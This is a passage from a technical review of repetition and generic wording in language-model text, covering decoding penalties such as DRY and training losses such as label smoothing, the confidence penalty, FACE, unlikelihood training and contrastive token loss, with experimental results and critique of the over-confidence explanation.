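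Dialogue legitimately repeats speaker names, and lists repeat their markers. DRY therefore stops each match at a "sequence breaker", such as a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, and never penalises the breakers. When Weidmann and colleagues removed the breakers in a test on structured text, the share of steps at which DRY penalised a token required by the format rose from 1.2% to 28%.

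DRY was tested on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Without a penalty, a new token extended a run of at least four tokens that had occurred before at 12.4% of steps. DRY reduced this to 6.5%, the multiplicative penalty to 8.3% and the presence penalty to 11.2%. A control that changed the logits of the same number of tokens, chosen at random, left it at 12.1%, so the reduction must come from finding the right tokens.

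The breakers also create a weakness, which Chen and Wang call a blind spot. Suppose a loop consists of a six-token line followed by a line break. When the sixth token is due, the match contains only the five tokens since the last break, so the penalty is 0.8 × 1.75³, or 4.3, however often the line repeats. With seven tokens between breakers the maximum penalty is 7.5, and with eight it is 13.1.

To test the effect of these ceilings, Chen and Wang inserted colons into ordinary sentences at regular intervals and repeated the sentences. With a colon after every six tokens, 61% of the passages that top-p had locked stayed locked under DRY, compared with only 0.2% when the colons came after every eight. When they instead inserted semicolons, which look similar but are not breakers, DRY broke all 2,843 locks. In text that six models generated freely, all 199 loops that appeared with DRY on had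 at most seven tokens between breakers.

Chen and Wang therefore added a second penalty, the count term, which ignores breakers. For each candidate token, it counts the earlier places where that token followed the same 24 tokens that precede it now. The penalty starts at 0.8 when there are two such places and triples with each additional one. The program applies the larger of this penalty and DRY's.

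The count term was tested on 1,800 structured answers from five models. Without any penalty, 348 answers contained a loop. DRY lowered the number to 167, and adding the count term lowered it to 34. With DRY alone, 150 answers looped until the length limit. None did with the count term added, though some loops still began and ended after a few copies.

### The cost to reasoning

A mathematical derivation repeats expressions many times, so DRY can penalise the correct next token. Chen and Wang measured accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a harder set of 500 mathematics problems.

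| Model and test | No penalty | DRY | DRY with count term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | 39.4% |

In one answer, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave its final answer as (a + 5)(a + 2). On other problems it ran out of tokens. DRY also cut the success rate from over 90% to about 10% on 12 tasks that required copying a text several times.

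Weidmann and colleagues found no such drop in accuracy for Llama-3-70B, which answered 92.1% of GSM8K questions correctly without DRY and 92.0% with it. Their version looked back 1,024 tokens, compared with 4,096 in Chen and Wang's. Shortening the window to 1,024 recovered 5 of the 14 points that Qwen had lost on MATH-500, so window length explains only part of the difference between the two results. The larger model and the easier test may explain the rest.

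The count term alone kept accuracy within one point of the result without a penalty in all four comparisons. It left 92 loops in the 1,800 structured answers, but only one reached the length limit. For reasoning, it seems better to allow a few repetitions and penalize them only when they accumulate.

A penalty on repeated tokens would stop even a calibrated model from looping under greedy decoding, because it changes how the candidate tokens are ranked. The success of these penalties therefore does not show that the models were over-confident. The loss of accuracy under DRY shows that some of the high probabilities it lowered were correct.

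### Entering a loop and staying in it

In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) treat entering a loop and staying in it as separate problems. Let R be the chance that a text enters a loop, let ρ be the highest chance of staying in it at any step, and let ℓ be the number of steps it must stay before repetition dominates the text. They give an upper limit on the chance of a repetitive text:

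R × ρ^ℓ.

Suppose R is 30% and ℓ is 60. If ρ is 0.99, the limit is 16%. Halving R lowers it to 8%, but reducing ρ from 0.99 to 0.97 lowers it to 5%. Small changes in the chance of staying have large effects because they compound over many steps. The true figure can exceed the limit, because the formula allows for only one stay in a loop and a text that leaves one loop can become repetitive in another.

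Lee and colleagues tested how much repetition depends on the tokens chosen as a loop begins. They generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and located the point where each loop began. They replaced the first two tokens there with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, then let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p sampling.

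The greedy result is more informative than the sampling result because greedy decoding would have produced the same loop again without the change, so the two new tokens must account for the improvement. With sampling, a fresh continuation might have avoided the loop anyway, since only 5.9% of sampled texts were repetitive. Even under greedy decoding, about four in ten loops continued or were replaced by new ones. The method also requires knowing in advance where a loop will begin, so a program cannot apply it while generating a text.

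Still, the result and the map experiments described earlier both suggest that many loops begin where the model has another reasonable choice. In the map experiments, Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples so that a branch's probability fell by 0.1 once the path had visited it. Greedy decoding then never revisited a branch and always reached the goal, up from 44% of the time. How often a model enters a loop also depends on the task. On mathematics contest problems, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy answers to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

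For staying in a loop, Lee and colleagues argue that the important quantity is the probability of plausible alternatives inside the sampling set. Under top-p, let a be the total probability of the tokens in the set that continue the loop and e the total probability of the others in the set. The chance of staying for another step is

ρ = a / (a + e).

Tokens outside the set don't count, however much total probability they have. The table gives three invented distributions for the next token in a loop. The tail is 10,000 equally improbable tokens.

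| Distribution | Loop token | Plausible alternative | Tail | Entropy | Chance of staying under top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 100% |
| More on the tail | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 100% |
| More on the alternative | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 91% |

The second distribution has the highest entropy, but the loop token is still the only one in the sampling set. The entropy rises less in the third, but the sampling set includes at least one other token, so the loop can end. A training method that makes a model's distributions less sharp therefore may not shorten its loops, because the effect depends on which tokens gain probability.

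Lee and colleagues apply this reasoning to pruned models, from which developers have removed some parameters to save memory. In their tests, removing parts of each layer and fine-tuning the result raised the share of repetitive texts from 26.6% to 63.1% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 12.4% under sampling. They suggest that pruning shifts some probability to tokens to which the original model gave very little, which makes a loop easier to enter. The pruned model may also favour a single option where the original had several good ones, which makes a loop harder to leave.

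If they are right, the same model can be too flat in one part of its distribution and too sharp in another, and a single change of temperature cannot correct both. Their two training methods, FOCUS and RePAIR, each target one of these faults. When they repeated sentences by hand, the chance of staying in the loop rose more slowly in models trained with FOCUS, and more slowly still with both methods. But they counted every other token in the vocabulary as an exit, including those that top-p would remove, so the measurement doesn't directly test whether the sampling set contained more exits.

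## Training experiments that penalise confidence: label smoothing and entropy regularisers

If over-confidence causes repetitive or generic text, training a model to be less confident should improve the text. Developers do this with an entropy regulariser, a term in the training loss that rewards spread-out predictions. The two best known are label smoothing and the confidence penalty. Both often improve translations and speech transcripts, but label smoothing has mostly not helped in studies that measured repetition or word choice.

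### Two ways to penalise confidence

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced label smoothing for a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. The usual training target gives the correct category a probability of 1. Label smoothing takes ε of that probability and divides it equally among all K categories, including the correct one. The correct category's target is then 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other category's is ε/K.

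In a language model, the categories are the tokens. With the four-token vocabulary from earlier and ε at 0.1, if the text continues with "all", the smoothed target is 0.925 for "all" and 0.025 for each of the other tokens. The push on a token's logit is its target minus the probability the model gives it. If the model already gives "all" 0.97, the usual loss still pushes its logit up by 0.03, while the smoothed loss pushes it down by 0.045.

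The smoothed loss can be split into two parts:

(1 − ε) × (usual loss) + ε × (average of −log p over the whole vocabulary).

If u is the uniform distribution, which gives every token 1/K, the average in the second part equals log K plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(u‖p) = Σ (1/K) log((1/K)/p).

Label smoothing therefore penalises the divergence of the uniform distribution from the model's.

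The confidence penalty instead subtracts β times the model's entropy from the usual loss. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tested it on six tasks and pointed out how closely it is related to label smoothing. The entropy H(p) equals log K minus the divergence in the other direction,

KL(p‖u) = Σ p log(p/(1/K)),

so subtracting βH(p) is the same as adding β KL(p‖u), apart from a constant.

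The direction of the divergence determines how much each token counts. Label smoothing weights all tokens equally, so a single token with almost no probability can make the penalty large. The confidence penalty weights each token by the model's own probability, so very improbable tokens hardly count. The table compares the two divergences for four distributions over four tokens.

| Model's distribution | KL(u‖p), label smoothing | KL(p‖u), confidence penalty |
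|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each | 0 | 0 |
| 0.44, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.97, then 0.01 each | 2.08 | 1.22 |
| 0.999997, then 0.000001 each | 8.98 | 1.39 |

The confidence penalty's divergence can never exceed log K, which is 1.39 here. Label smoothing's has no upper limit.

### What a penalised model would write

If a network could learn the best possible distribution under each loss, the usual loss would give the true frequencies of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 after "So long and thanks for". Label smoothing with ε at 0.1 would give 0.42, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.10, and a confidence penalty with β at 0.3 would give 0.40, 0.32, 0.17 and 0.11. Both would make the model under-confident about "all", but neither would change the order of the tokens, so the greedy output would stay the same. Real networks learn from limited data, however, so a penalty can also change how they rank the tokens.

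The usual loss already divides the probability between valid alternatives in the training data. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) gives the example of "Ich werde anfangen", translated once as "I will begin" and once as "I will start". Label smoothing also gives some probability to words that no translator would use.

Label smoothing gives every token some probability, which matters under plain sampling. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ε at 0.1, each token gets only 0.000002 from the smoothing, but together they get a tenth of the probability. A model that matched the smoothed target exactly would pick a random token at about one step in ten, so only 12% of its 20-token sentences would contain none. A temperature of 0.5 would almost eliminate the random tokens, because it squares the ratios between probabilities, but it would also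 undo much of the smoothing.

### Recovering from mistakes in beam search

Beam search compares whole texts, so the sharpness of the distributions can affect its choices. In *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, Chorowski and Jaitly (2016) studied this effect in a speech recogniser that writes a transcript one character at a time. They argue that the usual loss makes the network so confident that it stops indicating sensible alternatives, such as words that sound the same.

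Suppose the recogniser has output "the", and the next letter will determine whether the word is "their" or "there". A separate language model, which uses only the wording, gives "there" 50 times the probability of "their" in this sentence. If the recogniser gives "i" a probability of 0.999 and "r" 0.001, "their" still scores higher, because 0.001 × 50 is only 0.05. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, "there" scores higher, by 5 to 0.9.

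Chorowski and Jaitly first changed only the temperature of a trained network. Greedy decoding made the same errors at every temperature, because temperature does not change which token is most probable. Beam search found better transcripts as the temperature rose, provided that it was kept from ending them too early. The sharpness of the network's predictions was therefore interfering with the search.

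They then trained networks with two kinds of non-uniform smoothing. Unigram smoothing spreads the spare probability according to how common each character is. Neighbourhood smoothing, which they devised, spreads it over the characters just before and after the correct one in the transcript. For the "a" in "chase", the target is 0.9 for "a", about 0.036 each for "h" and "s", and about 0.014 each for "c" and "e". Without a separate language model, the share of wrong words in the test transcripts fell from 14.2% to 10.6% with unigram smoothing and 10.7% with neighbourhood smoothing.

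Much of this gain came from better predictions. Under greedy decoding, which ignores how sharp the predictions are, neighbourhood smoothing lowered the error rate on development data by nearly three percentage points. Raising the temperature of the smoothed network brought no further benefit. Chorowski and Jaitly suggest that a network trained with the usual loss learns little once it gives the correct character a probability near 1, because the gradients shrink towards zero and the parts of the network that process the sound stop improving.

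In an earlier speech recogniser, beam search had transcribed the same parts of a recording repeatedly when its score rewarded longer transcripts. Chorowski and Jaitly used a similar reward with a smoothed network and saw no such looping, which they tentatively attribute to the smoothing. They don't report the same test on an unsmoothed network, so the difference could have another cause.

### Gains when training data are scarce

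Pereyra and colleagues tested both regularisers on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. They trained a network with 66 million parameters for 55 passes over the collection. Test perplexity was 78.4 with the usual loss, 76.6 with label smoothing, 76.3 with unigram smoothing and 74.7 with the confidence penalty.

These results are evidence that the original network was over-confident. If its probabilities had been right, pulling them towards the uniform distribution would have raised the perplexity. The regularisers may also have helped the network learn better rankings, as in the speech experiment. Models are most likely to overfit in training like this, with 55 passes over a small collection.

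In English-to-German translation, much of the benefit of penalising confidence disappeared once the network had another protection against overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The table shows Pereyra and colleagues' BLEU scores.

| Regulariser | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Label smoothing | 22.4 | 23.5 |
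| Confidence penalty | 22.5 | 23.4 |

Pereyra and colleagues did not examine repetition or word choice in any of these tests.

### A family of regularisers

Meister and colleagues placed both regularisers in one family, controlled by a number α between 0 and 1. They mix the uniform distribution u with the model's distribution p to get m = (1 − α)u + αp. The regulariser measures how much the entropy of the mixture exceeds the weighted average of the two entropies:

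J = [H(m) − (1 − α)H(u) − αH(p)] / (α(1 − α)).

J becomes KL(p‖u), the confidence penalty, as α approaches 0, and KL(u‖p), label smoothing, as α approaches 1. When α is 0.5, J is 1.28 for the distribution that gives one token a probability of 0.97, and 1.52 for the sharpest distribution in the earlier table.

Label smoothing is the only member of the family that rules out zero probabilities. Its divergence includes −log p for every token, which becomes infinite if any p is zero. For every α below 1, the regulariser stays finite, which Meister and colleagues consider an advantage because a model should be able to learn that some continuations are impossible. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but it can come close. When they compared models with nearly the same entropy, 54% of the vocabulary had a probability below 0.000045 with the confidence penalty, and 38% with label smoothing.

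They then trained translation models with many values of α and many regularisation strengths. The table gives results with beam search on two German-to-English test sets, IWSLT'14 and the larger WMT'14. Entropy is shown as a fraction of its maximum.

| Training loss | IWSLT'14 BLEU | Entropy | WMT'14 BLEU | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 35.7 | 0.10 | 31.1 | 0.11 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 36.9 | 0.18 | 31.3 | 0.23 |
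| Label smoothing, tuned | 37.2 | 0.40 | 31.7 | 0.38 |
| Confidence penalty, tuned | 37.5 | 0.81 | 31.6 | 0.55 |
| Best α, tuned | 37.5 | 0.56 | 32.0 | 0.47 |

The best regularisation strengths were surprisingly high. Tuned label smoothing on IWSLT'14 corresponds to an ε of one third, so a third of the target probability was spread across the whole vocabulary regardless of the sentence.

The gains were smaller for summaries of news articles. Meister and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, BART, and scored its summaries with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Label smoothing and the confidence penalty each raised the score from 40.5 to 40.9.

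### Entropy and translation quality

Meister and colleagues found that BLEU rose with a model's entropy, levelled off and then fell. BLEU was more closely related to entropy than to the choice of regulariser, which is set by a parameter α. Normalised mutual information, which is 0 if two quantities are independent and 1 if each determines the other, was about 0.25 between entropy and BLEU and about 0.05 between α and BLEU. The choice of regulariser still had some effect, as scores began to fall at a lower entropy with label smoothing and its close relatives, and good scores required a more precise choice of regularisation strength.

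On IWSLT'14, the model trained with the confidence penalty tied for the best score, though it must have been badly under-confident. Its entropy was 0.81 of the maximum, which, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, is as spread out as an equal choice among about 1,700 tokens at every step. No German sentence gives a translator that many equally good next words. The scores therefore don't show that the unregularised models were over-confident and the best ones calibrated.

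The results for different decoding methods also make it doubtful that the gains came from better recovery in beam search. This table groups convolutional translation models, an older design, by entropy and gives their BLEU scores on the IWSLT'14 validation set.

| Entropy | Greedy decoding | Beam search, width 5 | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 | 32.8 | 34.3 | 26.0 |
| 0.3–0.45 | 33.6 | 35.0 | 15.2 |
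| 0.45–0.6 | 33.6 | 35.1 | 11.3 |
| 0.6–0.75 | 33.4 | 34.9 | 5.1 |
| 0.75–1 | 33.1 | 34.6 | 1.5 |

Beam search added 1.4 or 1.5 points to the greedy score in every group. If flatter distributions made recovery easier, as Meister and colleagues believe, it should have helped flat models more than sharp ones. The improvement from the first group to the second already appears under greedy decoding, so it must come from a different ranking of the tokens.

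Higher-entropy models generally ranked the words of the human reference translation lower and gave them less probability. But they also gave less probability to their own translations, and the gap between the two probabilities narrowed.

Plain sampling does badly with the models that have the flattest probability distributions, because the regularisers moved probability to unsuitable words. A regulariser that helps a translation program using beam search could therefore worsen the replies of a chatbot that uses sampling. Meister and colleagues suggest lowering the temperature to compensate.

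A higher BLEU or ROUGE score does not necessarily mean that the text is less repetitive or generic. Translation and summarisation also leave relatively little freedom in what to write, while loops and stock phrases are most common in stories and conversation.

### A direct test of repetition

Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, varied that freedom while keeping everything else the same. They trained models to translate German and Chinese talks into English, but cut the source sentences to a fixed percentage of their length. At 100% the task is ordinary translation, while at 10% the model receives only the first few words and has to generate most of the sentence without source text to translate. They tested eleven percentages, with and without label smoothing, and averaged the results over three runs.

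Translations made from the full source sentence repeated n-grams about as often as human translations did. Repetition under beam search increased steadily as the models received less of the source. Given a tenth of one sentence, a model wrote "A child, a child, a child" and continued that way to the end.

The models' distributions also became flatter as the source got shorter, because more continuations were possible. The flattest distributions therefore went with the most repetition. If over-confident, sharply peaked distributions were the main cause of repetition, we would expect the opposite.

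Label smoothing is a second way to flatten the distributions without making the task less constrained. It raised the entropy at every level, but Riley and Chiang report that it had "essentially no effect" on repetition at any beam width they used. It also made no difference to repetition in sampled text, but that text had no excess repetition to remove.

Riley and Chiang suggest that the models may not be sensitive enough to context. They compare these models with one that predicts each word only from how common it is. Such a model would write "the" again and again under greedy decoding and produce disfluent text under sampling, and its most probable text would be empty. These failures do not require over-confidence, and spreading probability evenly over the vocabulary would not make the model more sensitive to context.

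The experiment used small models that mostly wrote single sentences, so it doesn't cover the long loops that GPT-2 and reasoning models produce. It is still the most direct evidence on label smoothing and repetition, because it measured repetition itself and confirmed that smoothing raised the entropy.

### Common words and rare words

Label smoothing can make wording more generic. *Label Smoothing Improves Neural Source Code Summarization* (2023) trained six kinds of network to describe program code in English. With ε at 0.1, most scores for similarity to human descriptions improved. The total length of the descriptions stayed about the same, but the number of different words fell for every network on every data set, and kept falling as ε increased. The network whose scores improved most in this test also lost the most variety. Its count of different words fell by 29% with a vocabulary of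 10,000 words and by 40% with one of 44,000.

The paper concludes that label smoothing improves the scores by making the networks choose common words more often. A common word is a safe guess when a network is uncertain, because it will often match the human description. In a chatbot, choosing common words more often would make the replies dull.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Diversifying Dialog Generation via Adaptive Label Smoothing*, used greedy decoding to test label smoothing on two sets of conversations. They accept the over-confidence argument, but object that uniform smoothing gives plausible and absurd words the same probability. For example, "fun" should get more probability than "bank" after "I make the robots seem more".

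AdaLabel changes the target at every step in two ways. First, it sets the correct word's target according to the model's current prediction. If the correct word is already the model's top choice, with a probability of 0.6, its target is usually also 0.6, so training doesn't push the model to become more confident. If the correct word has a probability of only 0.1 and another word has 0.6, the correct word's target rises to about 0.99. Second, AdaLabel divides the remaining probability among words that a small additional network predicts to be plausible. This network's input includes the words before and after the correct word, but not the correct word.

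The table shows the distinct-2 scores and the share of rare words, which Wang and colleagues define as words occurring fewer than 100 times in the data set.

| Replies | DailyDialog distinct-2 | Rare words | OpenSubtitles distinct-2 | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 9.4% | 3.0% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| Label smoothing | 8.8% | 2.4% | 13.1% | 0.5% |
| AdaLabel | 23.5% | 8.5% | 22.9% | 1.5% |
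| Human | 37.7% | 13.7% | 43.2% | 4.8% |

Ordinary label smoothing made the replies slightly less varied on DailyDialog and more varied on OpenSubtitles, and it reduced the share of rare words on both. On OpenSubtitles, Wang and colleagues also plotted how confident each model was about frequent words. Label smoothing had removed many of the extremely high probabilities, yet the model used fewer rare words than before. (The confidence penalty raised variety and the share of rare words on both data sets.)

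AdaLabel did much better than ordinary smoothing on both measures, and each of its two changes contributed. On DailyDialog, distinct-2 fell from 23.5% to 15.0% when Wang and colleagues replaced the additional network's suggestions with a uniform distribution. It fell to 13.2% when they fixed the correct word's target instead of adapting it. Human judges found AdaLabel's replies on DailyDialog clearly more informative than those from ordinary smoothing, but showed no significant overall preference between the two.

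Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced over-confidence. But AdaLabel also trains the model strongly on correct words that it underrates, and uses a second network to indicate which alternatives fit. Both can change which word ranks first, which is all that matters in greedy decoding. The result is therefore clearer evidence for the benefit of better training targets than for that of lower confidence.

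### Other places to put the spare probability

*Similarity Based Label Smoothing For Dialogue Generation* (2021) makes the same objection to uniform smoothing. If the answer to "How are you doing?" is "I am doing good", "great" and "awesome" are nearly as suitable as "good", so the target should give them more probability than unrelated words.

This objection also applies to unigram smoothing. *Adaptive Label Smoothing with Self-Knowledge in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that uniform and unigram smoothing both use a distribution that stays the same throughout training. Unigram smoothing also favours common words in every context. With ε at 0.1, a word that makes up 5% of all text gets an extra 0.005 of target probability. This rarely changes the top-ranked word, but when it does, it makes the text more generic.

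### Label smoothing in large language models

Interest in label smoothing has revived because supervised fine-tuning can make large language models over-confident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports this over-confidence in every language it examines and considers label smoothing as a remedy. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, note that developers have not widely adopted label smoothing for fine-tuning.

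Memory is one obstacle to using label smoothing, because the efficient programs that compute the usual loss without storing the logits of the whole vocabulary often don't support it. Huang and colleagues wrote an implementation of the smoothed loss that needs 1,164 megabytes for 8,192 tokens of text and a vocabulary of 256,000, compared with 28,000 megabytes for a standard implementation.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing of 0.1. Smoothing lowered calibration error and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. It helped much less in Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters than in the 8-billion version. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that small models calculate their logits from a shorter vector. With a large vocabulary, this limits how sharp the model's distributions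 can become, so there is less over-confidence for smoothing to correct.

The three tests used, MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, are all multiple-choice. A model can become better calibrated on such questions without writing any less repetitively, and the results from translation and dialogue give little reason to expect its writing to become less repetitive.

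## Training experiments that penalise repeated or frequent words

Entropy regularisers lower a model's confidence in every context, whichever token it favours. Other training methods lower the probability of particular tokens, such as common words or words that have already appeared. In 2019 Jiang and colleagues tried both approaches on the same chatbots, so their experiment is one of the few direct tests of the over-confidence argument.

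### Frequency weights and the confidence penalty

Jiang and colleagues designed a frequency-aware loss, FACE, to correct the loss imbalance that they blamed for generic replies. It multiplies the usual loss for the correct token by a weight w, which is smaller for common tokens:

FACE = −w log p.

The best of their four versions first counts how often the trained chatbot uses each token in its own replies. If a token makes up a share f of the output, and the most common token a share f_max, the weight is

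w = 1 − f / f_max,

rescaled so that the weights average 1. Suppose the most common token makes up 10% of the output. Before rescaling, its weight is 0, a token that makes up 5% has a weight of 0.5, and a rare token has a weight close to 1. Another version keeps the weight at 1 unless the model's top choice is more common than the correct token. It then adds the difference between the two tokens' shares.

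The weights change what the best possible model would predict. In the earlier example, "yes" follows a context 90 times and "no" follows it 10 times. With weights of 0.5 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the loss is lowest when "yes" has a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.90. FACE would therefore make even a calibrated model under-confident about common words, which could make its replies more varied.

For the confidence penalty, they subtracted 0.01 times the entropy H from the usual loss. They also tried adding 1/H to the loss, which has no weight to tune. This version penalises sharp distributions much more heavily, adding 0.83 when the entropy is 1.21 and 5.9 when it is 0.17.

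Each method started from a chatbot already trained with the usual loss and trained it further in smaller batches. Extra training alone can change the replies, so the experiment included a chatbot that was trained further with the usual loss. The table gives results under greedy decoding for film subtitles and Twitter conversations.

| Further training | Subtitles distinct-1 | distinct-2 | BLEU | Twitter distinct-1 | distinct-2 | BLEU |
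|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 8.6% | 7.3 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 8.8 |
| Usual loss | 3.6% | 14.2% | 7.6 | 5.7% | 17.5% | 8.8 |
| Confidence penalty | 4.2% | 15.6% | 7.3 | 6.0% | 18.2% | 8.8 |
| 1/H penalty | 5.5% | 18.6% | 7.1 | 6.0% | 18.7% | 8.8 |
| FACE | 4.3% | 20.5% | 8.0 | 6.2% | 24.2% | 8.3 |
| FACE and confidence penalty | 4.6% | 18.3% | 7.9 | 6.1% | 23.5% | 8.3 |

On the subtitles, the chatbot trained with the confidence penalty scored 7 points higher on distinct-2 than the original. But further training with the usual loss accounts for 5.5 of those points, which leaves 1.4 for the penalty. On Twitter, the confidence penalty added 0.6 points to the score of the chatbot trained further with the usual loss. The 1/H penalty added 4.4 points on the subtitles and 1.1 on Twitter, while FACE added more than 6 on both. Combining FACE with the confidence penalty scored lower than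 FACE alone on both data sets.

Penalising confidence made the replies more varied, and the harsher penalty did so more, which modestly supports the over-confidence argument. But making common words less probable worked better. Jiang and colleagues used distinct-1 to decide when to stop training, so they selected every model partly for its variety. They didn't report the models' entropy or calibration, and under greedy decoding the penalties can only have worked by changing which tokens ranked first.

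Crowd workers compared replies to 1,000 Twitter conversations. They preferred the FACE chatbot's replies 38.6% of the time and the original chatbot's 21.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. Nobody rated replies from the chatbot trained with the confidence penalty. FACE didn't consistently improve variety when the chatbot trained with it from the start.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues penalise repetition itself. They see two flaws in the usual loss. It optimises the whole distribution and puts little weight on which token ranks first, and it trains the model only on human text, not on the model's own output. Their method, unlikelihood training, has one loss to address each flaw.

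The token-level loss adds a penalty for probability given to words that have already appeared:

−log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)).

The sum runs over the negative candidates, which are the distinct tokens c in the preceding text, except the correct next token. Many are common words, which are likely to have appeared already, so the loss also discourages generic text.

The table shows how the loss changes the pushes on the logits in the toy example when the correct next token is "your", the only negative candidate is "all", and α is 1.

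| Token | Probability | Push under the usual loss | Push under unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "your" (correct) | 0.15 | +0.85 | +0.97 |
| "all" (already used) | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.88 |
| "the" | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| "that" | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

The downward push on "all" doubles, and the pushes on "the" and "that" shrink. Once a single negative candidate has a probability above 0.5, the loss pushes every other token up, whether or not it fits. When that probability is 0.9, each incorrect token outside the preceding text gets an upward push of eight times its own probability.

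Unlikelihood training would reduce repetition even in a calibrated model. Suppose that at some point in a text, people repeat a certain earlier word half the time and write a certain new word the other half. The usual loss is lowest when the model gives each word a probability of 0.5. With the penalty weight α set to 1, the unlikelihood loss is lowest when the repeated word has a probability of one third, so greedy decoding picks the new word. We therefore cannot infer from a drop in repetition whether the original probability was too high.

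For the sequence-level loss, the model is given 50 tokens of human text and generates the next 100 by greedy decoding. If a token belongs to an n-gram that has already appeared in the continuation, the loss adds −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. Welleck and colleagues randomly mixed these updates with ordinary training updates, for 1,500 updates in total. The table shows their results on Wikipedia text.

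| Training | Repeated four-word runs, greedy | Repeated four-word runs, beam search | Top predictions that repeat a recent word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 44.2% | 52.3% | 62.7% | 25.6 |
| Token-level | 28.3% | 33.6% | 57.7% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 60.9% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 55.9% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | 48.7% | – |

The fourth column comes from predictions on human text. Sequence-level training hardly changed these predictions or the perplexity, yet it removed more than two thirds of the repetition in greedily decoded text. Most of the repetition must therefore have depended on how the model continued its own writing, which perplexity on human text doesn't measure.

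When both models used beam search, crowd workers preferred the one trained with both losses to the original in 41 of 50 comparisons. They also preferred it to top-p sampling from the original model, by 47 to 33, but that difference is not significant. Language researchers made the same choice by 30 to 6. Sequence-level training also reduced repetition in GPT-2. The share of four-word runs that were repeats fell from 50.6% to 4.2%, compared with 46.0% after fine-tuning on the same data with the usual loss. The usual loss gave a better perplexity, though, at 15.8 against 18.5.

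Welleck and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to penalising confidence in general. They penalised a random 10% of the tokens in the model's continuations, whether or not they were repeats. Each of these tokens was the model's top prediction, because greedy decoding had produced the continuations. On validation data, the share of four-word runs that were repeats fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when they penalised repeats.

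Lowering the probability of favoured tokens can thus reduce repetition without a rule to identify repeats. But repeats made up more than two fifths of the original model's output, so tokens chosen at random would often be repeats. Penalising 90% of the tokens left greedy text as repetitive as before (43.4%), although beam search still improved.

### Later training losses

ScaleGrad, which Lin, Han and Joty introduced in 2021, favours new words instead of penalising old ones. During training, it multiplies the probability of every token not yet in the text by a factor below 1, rescales the distribution and then applies the usual loss. The model learns to compensate by giving new words extra probability. For example, if the usual loss would teach the model to give a repeated word and a new word a probability of 0.5 each, ScaleGrad with a factor of 0.5 would teach it to give them one third and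 two thirds. In tests by Xu and colleagues, ScaleGrad lowered the share of repeated four-word runs in greedily decoded text from 44% to 23%, and perplexity barely changed.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, object that unlikelihood training also raises the probability of irrelevant tokens. Their contrastive token loss compares the correct token only with recent ones. If z is the correct token's logit and z_c is the logit of a recent token c, they add

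log(1 + Σ exp(z_c − z))

to the usual loss. The sum covers the preceding 60 tokens and counts a token again each time it occurs. With one recent token, the penalty is 0.13 if the correct token's logit is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. The penalty doesn't act on the logits of other tokens at all.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The contrastive loss lowered the share of repeated four-token runs in greedy text from 50.9% to 0.8%, below the human figure of 1.1%. Unlikelihood training with both losses reached 14.4%. Perplexity rose only from 18.0 to 18.7 on passages of 512 tokens, but from 26 to 64 on passages of 50 tokens. They attributed this to the difference in length between the training and test passages. Among pairs in which neither text was highly repetitive, human raters showed no significant preference between the contrastive loss and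 unlikelihood training.

Jiang and colleagues also plotted token probabilities, averaged over ten generated texts. With the usual loss, the model became more and more confident as it repeated itself. With the contrastive loss, the probabilities rose and fell, as they do in human text. After unlikelihood training, the model was so uncertain late in the text that the tokens it chose were barely more probable than the alternatives. At a higher learning rate, the same training often led the model to repeat a single token, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to this uncertainty. If they are right, too little confidence can also cause repetition.

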